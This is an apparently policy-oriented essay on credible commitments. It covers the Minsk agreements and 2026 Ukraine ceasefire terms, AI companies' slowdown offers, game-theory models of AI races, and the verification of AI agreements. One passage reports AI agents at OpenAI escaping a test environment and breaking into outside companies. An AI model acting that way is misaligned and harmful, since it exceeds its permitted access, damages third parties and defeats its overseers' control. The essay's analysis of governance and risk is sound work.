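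An occupier also has a reason to wait, because governments sometimes recognize other states' conquests after first refusing to. Britain recognized Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in 1938, two years after it was complete. The United States recognized Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020.

Leaving legal ownership of seized land unresolved can make peace less stable, because the state that lost the land keeps a legal claim it may later be strong enough to enforce. In 1994 a ceasefire left Armenian forces in control of Nagorno-Karabakh and the surrounding parts of Azerbaijan, which no other country recognized as Armenian. Azerbaijan used its oil revenue to build a stronger army, retook much of the land in 2020 and took the rest in 2023, when more than 100,000 Armenians fled. Recognizing the occupier's ownership might remove that danger, but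 it would increase the reward for the original seizure.

### The Minsk agreements

After taking Crimea, Russia supported an armed revolt in the Ukrainian regions of Donetsk and Luhansk, together known as Donbas, and in August 2014 it sent in regular troops. The separatist leaders and representatives of Ukraine, Russia and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) signed a ceasefire in Minsk on 5 September. A further agreement that month called for a buffer zone. By January 2015 heavy fighting had resumed, and the parties signed a new, more detailed agreement on 12 February.

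| Term of February 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ceasefire from 15 February | Russian-backed forces took the town of Debaltseve three days later, and fighting continued at a lower level for years |
| Heavy weapons to leave a zone 50 to 140 km wide | Both sides withdrew some and repeatedly brought weapons back |
| Foreign troops and mercenaries to leave | Russia denied having troops there |
| Constitutional reform and special status for the separatist areas | The reform stalled after a first vote, and the main parts of the special-status law never took effect |
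| Local elections under Ukrainian law | The parties never agreed on how to hold them |
| Ukraine to regain control of the border, starting the day after the elections | Ukraine never regained control |

The OSCE had several hundred unarmed civilian observers in the area. They listened for explosions and gunfire, visited weapons depots, and used cameras and drones to watch places they couldn't safely visit, especially at night. They counted about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017. But armed men often turned the observers back, mostly in separatist territory, and the observers generally did not say in their daily reports which side was to blame.

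OSCE monitors could see little of the 400 kilometres of border that Ukraine no longer controlled, where weapons and soldiers could enter from Russia. A separate OSCE team worked at only two checkpoints on the Russian side, until Russia ended its mandate in 2021. In August 2018 an OSCE drone filmed convoys entering and leaving Ukraine at night on a dirt road where there was no official crossing.

The observers' findings had few consequences because nobody was responsible for using them to judge violations and impose penalties. Russian and Ukrainian officers ran a joint centre for resolving incidents, but the Russians left it in December 2017. Russia could block action in the UN Security Council and the OSCE. In March 2015 the European Union tied its main economic sanctions to full implementation of the agreement. This kept the sanctions in place, but Russia faced the same penalty however often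 its side broke the ceasefire. Even the capture of Debaltseve did not lead the other parties to abandon the agreement.

Russia and Ukraine blame each other for the failure of the Minsk agreement. Russia says Ukraine refused to carry out the political terms, and the text supports Russia on one point, since it let Ukraine regain control of the border only after elections. Ukraine says it could not hold a free vote in towns controlled by armed groups and Russian troops. In *The Minsk Conundrum* (Chatham House, 2020), Duncan Allan traces the dispute to incompatible aims. Ukraine wanted the agreement to restore its sovereignty, while Russia wanted it to give the separatist areas enough power to limit Ukraine's independence.

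In December 2022 the former German chancellor Angela Merkel, who had helped negotiate the Minsk agreements, said that they had given Ukraine time to become stronger. Vladimir Putin took this as proof that the West had never meant to carry them out. Her remark is also consistent with what any weaker side ordinarily wants from a ceasefire, which is time to strengthen itself. Russia used the same years to prepare a much larger war.

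Ukraine and Russia both failed to carry out political terms of the Minsk agreements that they disliked. But Russia also claimed to be only a mediator, so it never accepted that the clause on foreign troops applied to it. In January 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that the separatist areas of eastern Ukraine had been under Russia's effective control since May 2014. Putin recognized these areas as independent states on 21 February 2022, said the next day that the Minsk agreements no longer existed, and invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

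### The terms under discussion in late 2026

Ukraine and the United States produced a 20-point draft in December 2025. The Vietnamese news site Soha, citing Le Monde, reports that it proposed withdrawing both armies from an economic zone in the Ukrainian-held part of Donbas and using international forces to keep them out. Ukrainians would first have voted on the zone in a referendum. The war with Iran then interrupted the American mediation for eight months, according to the Ukrainian site Glavred.

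Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. They agreed in principle to exchange prisoners but made no breakthrough on land or security. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that on 4 December European, Ukrainian and American officials prepared for another round, but Russia had not agreed to a date. Britain and France accused Russia that day of "blatant stalling tactics".

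Zelensky has publicly accepted a ceasefire along the front line. On 29 November he called this a major compromise and said that Ukraine would not recognize the annexations, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (2026). An unnamed American official had described a similar freeze to Washington Post columnist David Ignatius in October. NV's *U.S. and Europe draft new four-point Ukraine peace plan* (2026) notes that the front moves daily, so the parties would still have to agree on where the line is.

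Russia would keep the land it holds, about 20 percent of Ukraine according to a Reuters figure cited by Soha. An unnamed American official defended this to the New York Post by saying that borders had moved throughout history, the Hindustan Times reports. In the German government's *Joint Statement* (Bundesregierung, 2026), published after a meeting in Berlin on 19 November, the leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine repeated that nobody may change borders by force and said that Russia's frozen assets would stay frozen until it ended the war and compensated Ukraine. NV, citing the New York Times, reports that in late September the United States had proposed giving Russia access to frozen assets in return for only a partial ceasefire.

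Russia wants more territory than it holds. In Abu Dhabi it demanded all of Donbas, including the part of Donetsk that Ukraine still controls, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine. Dixon's *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* describes the demand as four entire regions. Meduza's *U.S. and Europe are developing a new plan* (2026) recounts that in October a Reuters source close to the Kremlin said Putin would return to negotiations only after capturing the rest of Donbas. Russia returned within a month without having captured it, but had not dropped the demand.

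The proposed guarantees follow Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. On 19 November the American envoy Jared Kushner said that Russia had become comfortable with this idea. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called even "quasi-membership" in NATO unacceptable, according to The Daily Beast's *Russia Humiliates Kushner Over His Big Claim on Peace Talks*. The Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* reports an unnamed American official's claim that Putin is more flexible in private.

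The same article reports, citing unnamed sources, that American negotiators have ruled out sending troops or setting up bases. France, Germany and Britain have led planning for a multinational force that would deploy after a ceasefire, but Russian officials in Abu Dhabi called foreign troops a "legitimate target". Zelensky says he has seen nothing in writing about who would defend Ukraine. He confirms that the Americans have asked whether Ukraine would leave Donbas in return for joining NATO.

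Enforcement may instead depend mainly on sanctions. Mint's *Ukraine could get NATO-style security, Putin could keep seized land* also relays a New York Post report that sanctions would ease after a deal and return within 24 hours if Russia broke it. The Bulgarian site Fakti cites Ignatius's source for a different version, in which sanctions would return if Russia massed troops for a new invasion. Russia would also pull its troops back from the border after a ceasefire, and NATO troops would move into Ukraine if Russia attacked again.

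### Land and the next attack

Russia has used land it kept to launch another attack. In February 2022 its troops advanced from Crimea, which it had seized in 2014, and took the city of Kherson within about a week, while the advance on Kyiv from the north failed. The land Russia has taken since then also connects it to Crimea, which makes troops there easier to supply.

A freeze on the current front line would let Russia keep these advantages but give it no new positions. Ukraine would also keep the fortified cities of northern Donetsk, which Russia has been trying to reach for years. Giving up the rest of Donbas would hand Russia those defences without a battle. This resembles the surrender of the Czech fortifications at Munich, and Powell accepts that a loss of this kind could shift the balance enough to cause a war.

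NATO membership could compensate Ukraine for giving up Donbas only if Ukraine joined before it withdrew. Every member has to approve a new one, so if Ukraine withdrew first, it could lose its defences and then wait years for a vote that might fail. If Ukraine joined first, Russia would have to trust it to withdraw afterwards. The two steps could happen together under international supervision, but Russia publicly rejects Ukrainian membership on any terms.

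### Warning time

A large invasion would probably be visible in advance. About three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, satellites showed its forces gathering near the border, and the United States began warning its allies. Russia eventually had well over 100,000 troops in place. Several European governments saw the same build-up and still doubted that Putin would attack, and better monitoring would not have settled that disagreement because it was about his intentions.

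The reported pullback would help by making preparations for another attack slower and harder to explain as an exercise. It would need a stated distance, limits on fuel and ammunition stores, and observers or sensors on the Russian side of the line. The leaders in Berlin mentioned an American-led mechanism to monitor a ceasefire, but their statement does not give it access to Russian territory. Satellites could partly make up for the lack of access, though they might miss a small force like the soldiers without insignia who seized Crimea in 2014.

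A rule that brings sanctions back automatically also needs to define a breach. At the rate the OSCE recorded in 2017, observers would report about 1,100 violations a day. If every shot counted, the sanctions would return on the first day and Russia would have no further reason to comply. If only an invasion counted, Russia could take a village or a hill without penalty. A better rule would grade the penalties, with a partial return of sanctions for seizing any land or bringing heavy weapons into a banned zone, and a full return for a major attack.

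One reported version of the sanctions rule would penalize Russia within 24 hours of an attack. That is fast by the standards of Minsk or the Iran agreement, but the fighting would already have begun. The other version would penalize Russia for massing troops. This penalty could come early enough to prevent the war, but governments would have to act on evidence that Russia would dispute, as it did in the winter of 2021–22.

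### Would the guarantors act?

Sanctions would return quickly only if governments had suspended them rather than repealed them. The European Union normally needs the agreement of every member to impose sanctions, so it would have to approve their return in advance. The October plan would also let cheap Russian oil and gas flow to Europe again, with Russia and Ukraine sharing the profits. Russia would then have a steady income to lose, as it would under the instalments that Schwarz and Sonin recommend. But European governments would pay more for energy if they enforced the deal, so they might hesitate to do so.

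A military guarantee is harder to make credible. Article 5 lets each NATO member decide what action it considers necessary, and the version for Ukraine is vaguer. The leaders in Berlin spoke of a binding commitment to take measures after an attack, "subject to national procedures". Kushner wrote in a post, reproduced by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, that an American guarantee would be subject to congressional processes. He added that Trump would approve one only if the other arrangements made it highly unlikely ever to be invoked. A guarantor may reasonably want that condition, but Russia could conclude from it that the United States does not expect to fight.

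Ukraine has received weak promises before. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons left on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders but not to defend them.

NATO's members have the force and the interest in Ukraine's survival that Walter would expect of a credible guarantor, but they have avoided fighting Russia directly since 2022. Stationing foreign troops in Ukraine would make their promise to defend it more believable. If none of those troops were American, Russia might still doubt that the United States, the strongest guarantor, would join the fighting. Russia also says it would attack any foreign troops sent to Ukraine.

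Guarantors would be more likely to keep a promise of weapons and money than a promise to fight, because they already provide both. NATO members have pledged 70 billion euros in military support for 2026 and at least as much for 2027. Such support also makes Ukraine less dependent on other countries fighting for it. Suppose Russia would gain 40 points from a new attack if no guarantor fought, and lose 60 if they did. Russia would be deterred only if it thought the chance of their fighting was above 40 percent. If a stronger Ukrainian army cut the possible gain to 10 points, a chance above about 14 percent would be enough.

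Any limit on Ukraine's army would therefore weaken the most dependable part of the package. According to the Azerbaijani site Minval, Zelensky has said he would put a deal to a referendum if it set no such limit and included reliable guarantees and money for reconstruction. Dixon reports that Russia still demands that Ukraine demilitarize.

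## Can a state or company that raced ahead in AI credibly offer to slow down?

A company or state that leads in AI can credibly offer to slow down if it gives something up at once, or if others can see and punish a return to racing. Most of the offers that AI companies made in 2026 meet neither condition. In these offers, companies ask governments to prepare for a slowdown, promise to join one if others do, or let outsiders watch them, and they could go back on any of these offers and lose little. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit its development.

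### What counts as defection without a treaty?

No treaty limits how fast anyone may develop AI, so a party that races ahead has broken no agreement. It may still have defected if everyone would gain from mutual restraint, but people disagree about whether everyone would.

Some accusations concern a company's own promises. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody while rivals carried on. Anthropic broke no contract, because it had made the pledge to the public and could revise it, but anyone who relied on that pledge has reason to trust the next one less.

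Anthropic also faces the charge that it races while urging restraint. On 4 June 2026 it said the world should have the option of slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before and had recently reached a valuation of $965 billion, so some observers suspected a publicity exercise. Ojha answers in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept making them as Anthropic caught up. This is some evidence that he is sincere, but a sincere company can still gain by racing.

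American officials accuse Chinese companies of evading export controls on advanced chips. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia, which designs the chips, replied that DeepSeek had used chips it acquired lawfully. China never agreed to the controls. It says that Washington is abusing the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry, which would make the controls themselves a defection by the United States.

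A similar argument concerns distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model and so acquires some of the rival's abilities cheaply. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it through thousands of fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek has denied that its R1 model learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it acknowledged that the web pages it trained on may have contained text from other models. Writers have made a related complaint against American companies, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

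Whoever is right, the leader still has the better models, chips, research and revenue it gained by racing ahead. A company can delete a model and a state can lift its controls on chips, but researchers cannot unlearn how they trained the model. The lead may also grow faster over time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Taken far enough, this would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Claude already writes more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code. If this speeds up research, a small lead could become a large one before anyone negotiates a response.

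### What the companies offered in 2026

In June, Anthropic called for the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (work on the most capable systems), as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic thought a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among several well-resourced companies in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports that Anthropic would slow down only if the others verifiably did so too.

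A conditional promise like this requires nothing of Anthropic until others meet the condition. Nobody has yet built a system that could verify a slowdown, so nobody can test whether Anthropic would keep its word. Some critics also reject Anthropic's reasons for wanting the option to slow down. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

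A statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The blogger Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that it asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. He thinks this helped it attract signatures from people who disagree about how great the danger is. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Amodei signed it. By one count, the signatories included about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's.

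The statement doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, but in it senior people say publicly that a slowdown may be necessary, which could make it harder for them to oppose one later. They also have a legal reason to want the government involved. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, mentioned antitrust law, which can penalize competitors that agree among themselves to hold back a product. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them at once.

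OpenAI had meanwhile paused some of its own work. In July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI lost time by pausing, so the pause is better evidence of restraint than a signature. But OpenAI was responding to a danger in its own systems, and it could resume whenever it chose.

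In its safety policy, OpenAI also pledges to pause development at a risk level it calls "critical" until it has better controls. Several outside experts thought the break-in might have reached that level, but Nolan reported at the time that OpenAI had not confirmed it. A company that judges its own compliance can formally keep such a pledge without pausing, by deciding that the condition has not been met.

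Outside evaluators could make that harder. Amodei's 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing them inside AI companies, along with coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Both companies would give up some secrecy. The evaluators could warn others that a company was training a dangerous system if they could see the relevant work and were free to publish their findings. They would not slow development by themselves, but they could verify a limit on training if the companies or governments agreed on one.

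On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei had asked for much more in an earlier essay. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his proposal for compulsory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as regulators can ground an aircraft.

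| Offer | What the promiser gives up now | What it keeps | If it reneges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised policy, February | Nothing new, since it weakened an earlier pledge | The right to continue when rivals are close | Criticism, and it can revise the policy again |
| Anthropic's call, June | Nothing until others verifiably slow down | Models, chips, research and revenue | No agreed penalty |
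| Employees' statement, July | Nothing | All of the above | Embarrassment for those who signed |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, September | Some secrecy | All of the above, and control of its own pace | The evaluators may object in public |
| White House accord, September | Some freedom from outside audit | Control of its own pace | No legal penalty |

The American government could enforce a limit on American companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 because of export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These actions restricted access to finished models, but a slowdown would also have to cover training and research inside the companies, which are harder to see.

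### Would a slowdown freeze the leader's advantage?

Critics and defenders of a leader that proposes a slowdown have different kinds of slowdown in mind. Critics suspect that the leader wants to lock in its position while it is ahead. Defenders reply that a slowdown hurts the leader most, because it has the most valuable research to delay and the largest lead to lose.

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If it alone stops training for six months, it loses the whole lead. If everyone stops for six months, it keeps its lead and can go on selling the best model. If everyone instead agrees not to go beyond the leader's present level, rivals can catch up while the leader waits. A leader accused of proposing a pause to protect its lead could therefore offer this limit instead, though more companies would then have systems at the level that had caused concern.

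The charge also explains why a company that is behind might refuse. ETV Bharat reported that in mid-September Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. In his view, a company can wait when it has reason to, without a common rule. In August he had written of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this line as part of a wider American belief that a race is under way.

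Meta's models trailed those of Anthropic and OpenAI, so it had more to lose from a freeze, but this does not prove Zuckerberg wrong about the risk. Others at Meta disagree with him. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement, and in November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. If Meta stayed out, a voluntary slowdown would not meet Anthropic's condition that the companies near the frontier agree to it.

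The financial pressure against any slowdown is large. Axios attributes about 40 percent of the American stock market's value to expectations about AI. A company that slows down may have to explain to shareholders why it spent so much on chips it is not fully using, even if its rivals have slowed down too.

### What the United States and China agreed

After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the next meeting was due by November. The two governments would also set up a channel to discuss serious incidents, although it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, as a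 joint commission can after a ceasefire.

After Trump and Xi met again in China in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organization in Washington, agreed with the aim but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defined which decisions must be left to humans. Compliance would also be hard to check, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is still involved in the decision.

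Neither the September measures nor the November understanding limits the chips a country may use, the size of its training runs or the abilities of its models. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. That position seems to rule out much of what his government was asked to support in the July statement.

The United States still restricts sales of advanced chips to China, though it licenses some, including Nvidia's H200. If both countries slowed down while the restrictions stayed in force, China would have fewer advanced chips whenever the race resumed. China would therefore have reason to ask for chips in return for slowing down, but the United States could reasonably fear that the chips would help China race.

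Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American race could therefore create the rival Washington fears. But intentions are hard to establish. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues also warn that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so each government could believe it was ahead.

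### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which only the threat of later punishment can make a promise to slow down credible.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks, face a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to defect only if it expects the other to defect.

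Their argument starts from two assumptions made by people who favour a race. One is that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that states understand this and care above all about their survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that on these assumptions a race is extremely dangerous even for the state that is ahead:

- Its rivals might attack its data centres before it finished. If they could steal its research instead, they would keep pace, and it would gain no lasting advantage.
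- It might lose control of a system that could defeat any army, including its own. Competition would leave little time to develop safeguards.
- The few people who controlled the system could overpower the rest of the country, which would endanger the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

They illustrate the resulting choice with payoffs like these, where state A's payoff comes first. Their own table has the 0 and the 2 swapped, which contradicts their definition of a trust dilemma and is probably a misprint.

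| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will pause with probability q, A can expect 10q by pausing and 2q + (1 − q) by racing, so it should pause if q is above 1/9. This threshold is low because racing alone is assumed to be worth only 2. If it were worth 9, q would have to be above 1/2, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much a government values winning alone, given the chance of a war or an uncontrolled system.

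A state can still race in a trust dilemma if it does not trust its rival. In another of their examples, the United States believes that building ASI carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore races, but it would hold back if it thought the chance of China building ASI was below 10 percent.

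A conditional promise can help in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. If A credibly commits to pause only as long as B does, and can see at once whether B is racing, B's best reply is to pause too, because A would race if B did. An offer like Anthropic's in June would then be useful. But if A is slow to notice a breach, B gains in a prisoner's dilemma by racing in secret until A finds out, and A has the same incentive. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to race while the other pauses, so each needs only enough evidence to be confident that the other has paused.

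### When is a pause in a state's own interest?

Roussel and colleagues model a race between two states to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). The race can be a prisoner's dilemma, a trust dilemma or neither, depending on how bad it would be to lose control of ASI. Each state chooses to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to build ASI first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both. If a pausing state wins, there is no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and C is the harm from catastrophe.

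A state prefers to pause when its rival is pausing if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × r − 1.

Here r is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, and s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, which is 0.85. B is (1 − s)/σ, where a higher σ means that speed has less effect on who wins. To pause while the rival races, a state needs a higher C:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × r − 1.

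The table gives the results for two equally capable states.

| Assumptions | A joint pause is stable if C is at least | Each would pause even alone if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser shares some benefits (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first case, a government that thinks losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win is good will honour a joint pause only if it trusts its rival to do the same. If losing control would be only as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Sharing the benefits of AI makes a pause easier to sustain because the loser has less to fear.

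A large lead changes the result. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. It will pause even if the laggard races, provided C is at least 1.4. The laggard will join the pause only if C is at least 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader's offer to slow down is credible because slowing down is in its own interest, but the laggard exploits it by racing.

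The model makes simplifying assumptions that favour a pause. It treats a pause as perfectly safe, although pausing would not guarantee that anyone had learned to control ASI. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but in their equations one state always builds it. States also choose only once, so neither can pause first and secretly resume. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

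What matters in practice is how governments perceive the danger. C. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking it more seriously, citing opinion polls and two events from 2023, the Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

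A leader could also keep developing AI and share some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to stop. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model this bargain on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology with countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

Two states start with different amounts of AI knowledge. In each round, each decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery might be transformative AI (TAI), which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing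 permanently.

The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer risks being overtaken. Both have fewer accidents, since the laggard adopts only technology the leader has already tested. But the laggard accepts that the leader will reach transformative AI (TAI) first.

Whether both will keep the bargain depends on the size of the gap. In one example, the leader has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each round, and one discovery in ten leads to TAI. Each piece of knowledge the leader shares lowers its payoff by 0.45 points a round and raises the laggard's by the same amount. The winner of the race to TAI gains 1 point in every later round, and the loser loses 4.

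| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race, since it might overtake | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Would stop | Would share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Would stop | Prefers not to share, since it is safely ahead | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the stakes of TAI are high and each ordinary discovery brings a moderately large benefit. If losing the race lowers a party's payoff by only 1 point a round instead of 4, the laggard would stop at any gap, but the leader would not fear losing enough to share. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own, and if they bring a great deal, no gap produces the effect.

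A leader's offer to share may therefore be credible if it is made soon, but worthless if it is made later. Nobody has worked out how to measure the gap between real companies or countries in this way, and a rival that is only a few months behind may have far fewer chips. Stafford and Trager suggest a simpler rule for real agreements, under which the leader would hand over all its research up to a certain date.

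They also consider a laggard that can do research in secret, and so may receive the leader's technology while trying to overtake it. The bargain can still hold if TAI is far off, or if accidents are likely or harmful enough that secret research is not worth the risk. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share something every few rounds. But a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, which the laggard will take for a breach.

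An offer of cash is sometimes less credible than an offer to share technology. If the leader only pays cash, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still can. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that reneges. In other cases, only cash works. The threat to race forever also has the same weakness as grim trigger, since both sides might prefer to resume the bargain after a breach.

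A leader can let another country use its models through the leader's servers, which shares the economic benefits but lets the leader cut off access at any time. Handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is irreversible. The laggard could keep the weights if the leader reneged, but it could also use them to return to the race. To persuade China to give up its most ambitious projects, the United States might have to share power as well as benefits, for example by giving China a say in how the most capable systems are used.

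The evidence from the treaty is mixed. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and the superpowers added guarantees of civilian technology to win them over. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, though alliances and security guarantees also help explain this. Stafford and Trager acknowledge studies that found that countries were more likely to pursue weapons if they had received civilian nuclear help. A country that received the leader's AI technology might likewise find it easier to start racing again.

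### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) proposes that rivals agree to share the gains from AI while each still thinks it might lose. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain an overwhelming advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each has an even chance of winning. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

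The gamble also averages about 5,000 units, so a government that cared only about averages would be indifferent between the gamble and the deal. Forethought instead assumes that a government values equal proportional gains equally, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. Under that assumption, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, and both sides would much prefer the deal.

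An even split becomes less attractive to the leader as its lead grows. If its chance of winning is 90 percent, the gamble is worth about 4,000 units to it, so it still prefers to split. Above about 92 percent it will refuse an even split, though it might accept a larger share. By then the laggard would settle for very little, and once the leader has won, it has no selfish reason to offer anything. So a leader's offer to share is easier to believe while its lead is uncertain, and both sides lose by waiting to see who pulls ahead.

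An agreement that both sides liked when they signed it could still break down later, because a side that came to expect to win by breaking it would have less reason to fear sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step, so that neither could win by a single breach and each could punish small ones. But this requires each side to see the other's capabilities, and a decisive technology might be easy to develop in secret.

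The two countries could also begin with an agreement lasting about 20 years and negotiate the next stage later. That would protect both from terms they came to regret, but each might race before the deadline to strengthen its bargaining position. More ambitious proposals would have AI systems punish breaches automatically, or would create a joint AI-run force that could act against either country. Each government would then have to trust that its rival had not tampered with the system. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not.

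## How could an AI settlement be verified?

Inspectors could already verify part of an AI settlement by counting the chips in known data centres, watching them with cameras and interviewing staff. But inspectors could not prove that a violator had deleted every copy of a model, and engineers have not yet built most of the instruments that would show what the chips are doing.

### What a violator can give back

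A violator can hand over money or chips, and the other side can count them. Models are harder to give back. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a copy fits on a portable drive. An inspector who watches a company erase one copy does not learn whether others exist. Research findings cannot be given back, because people remember them.

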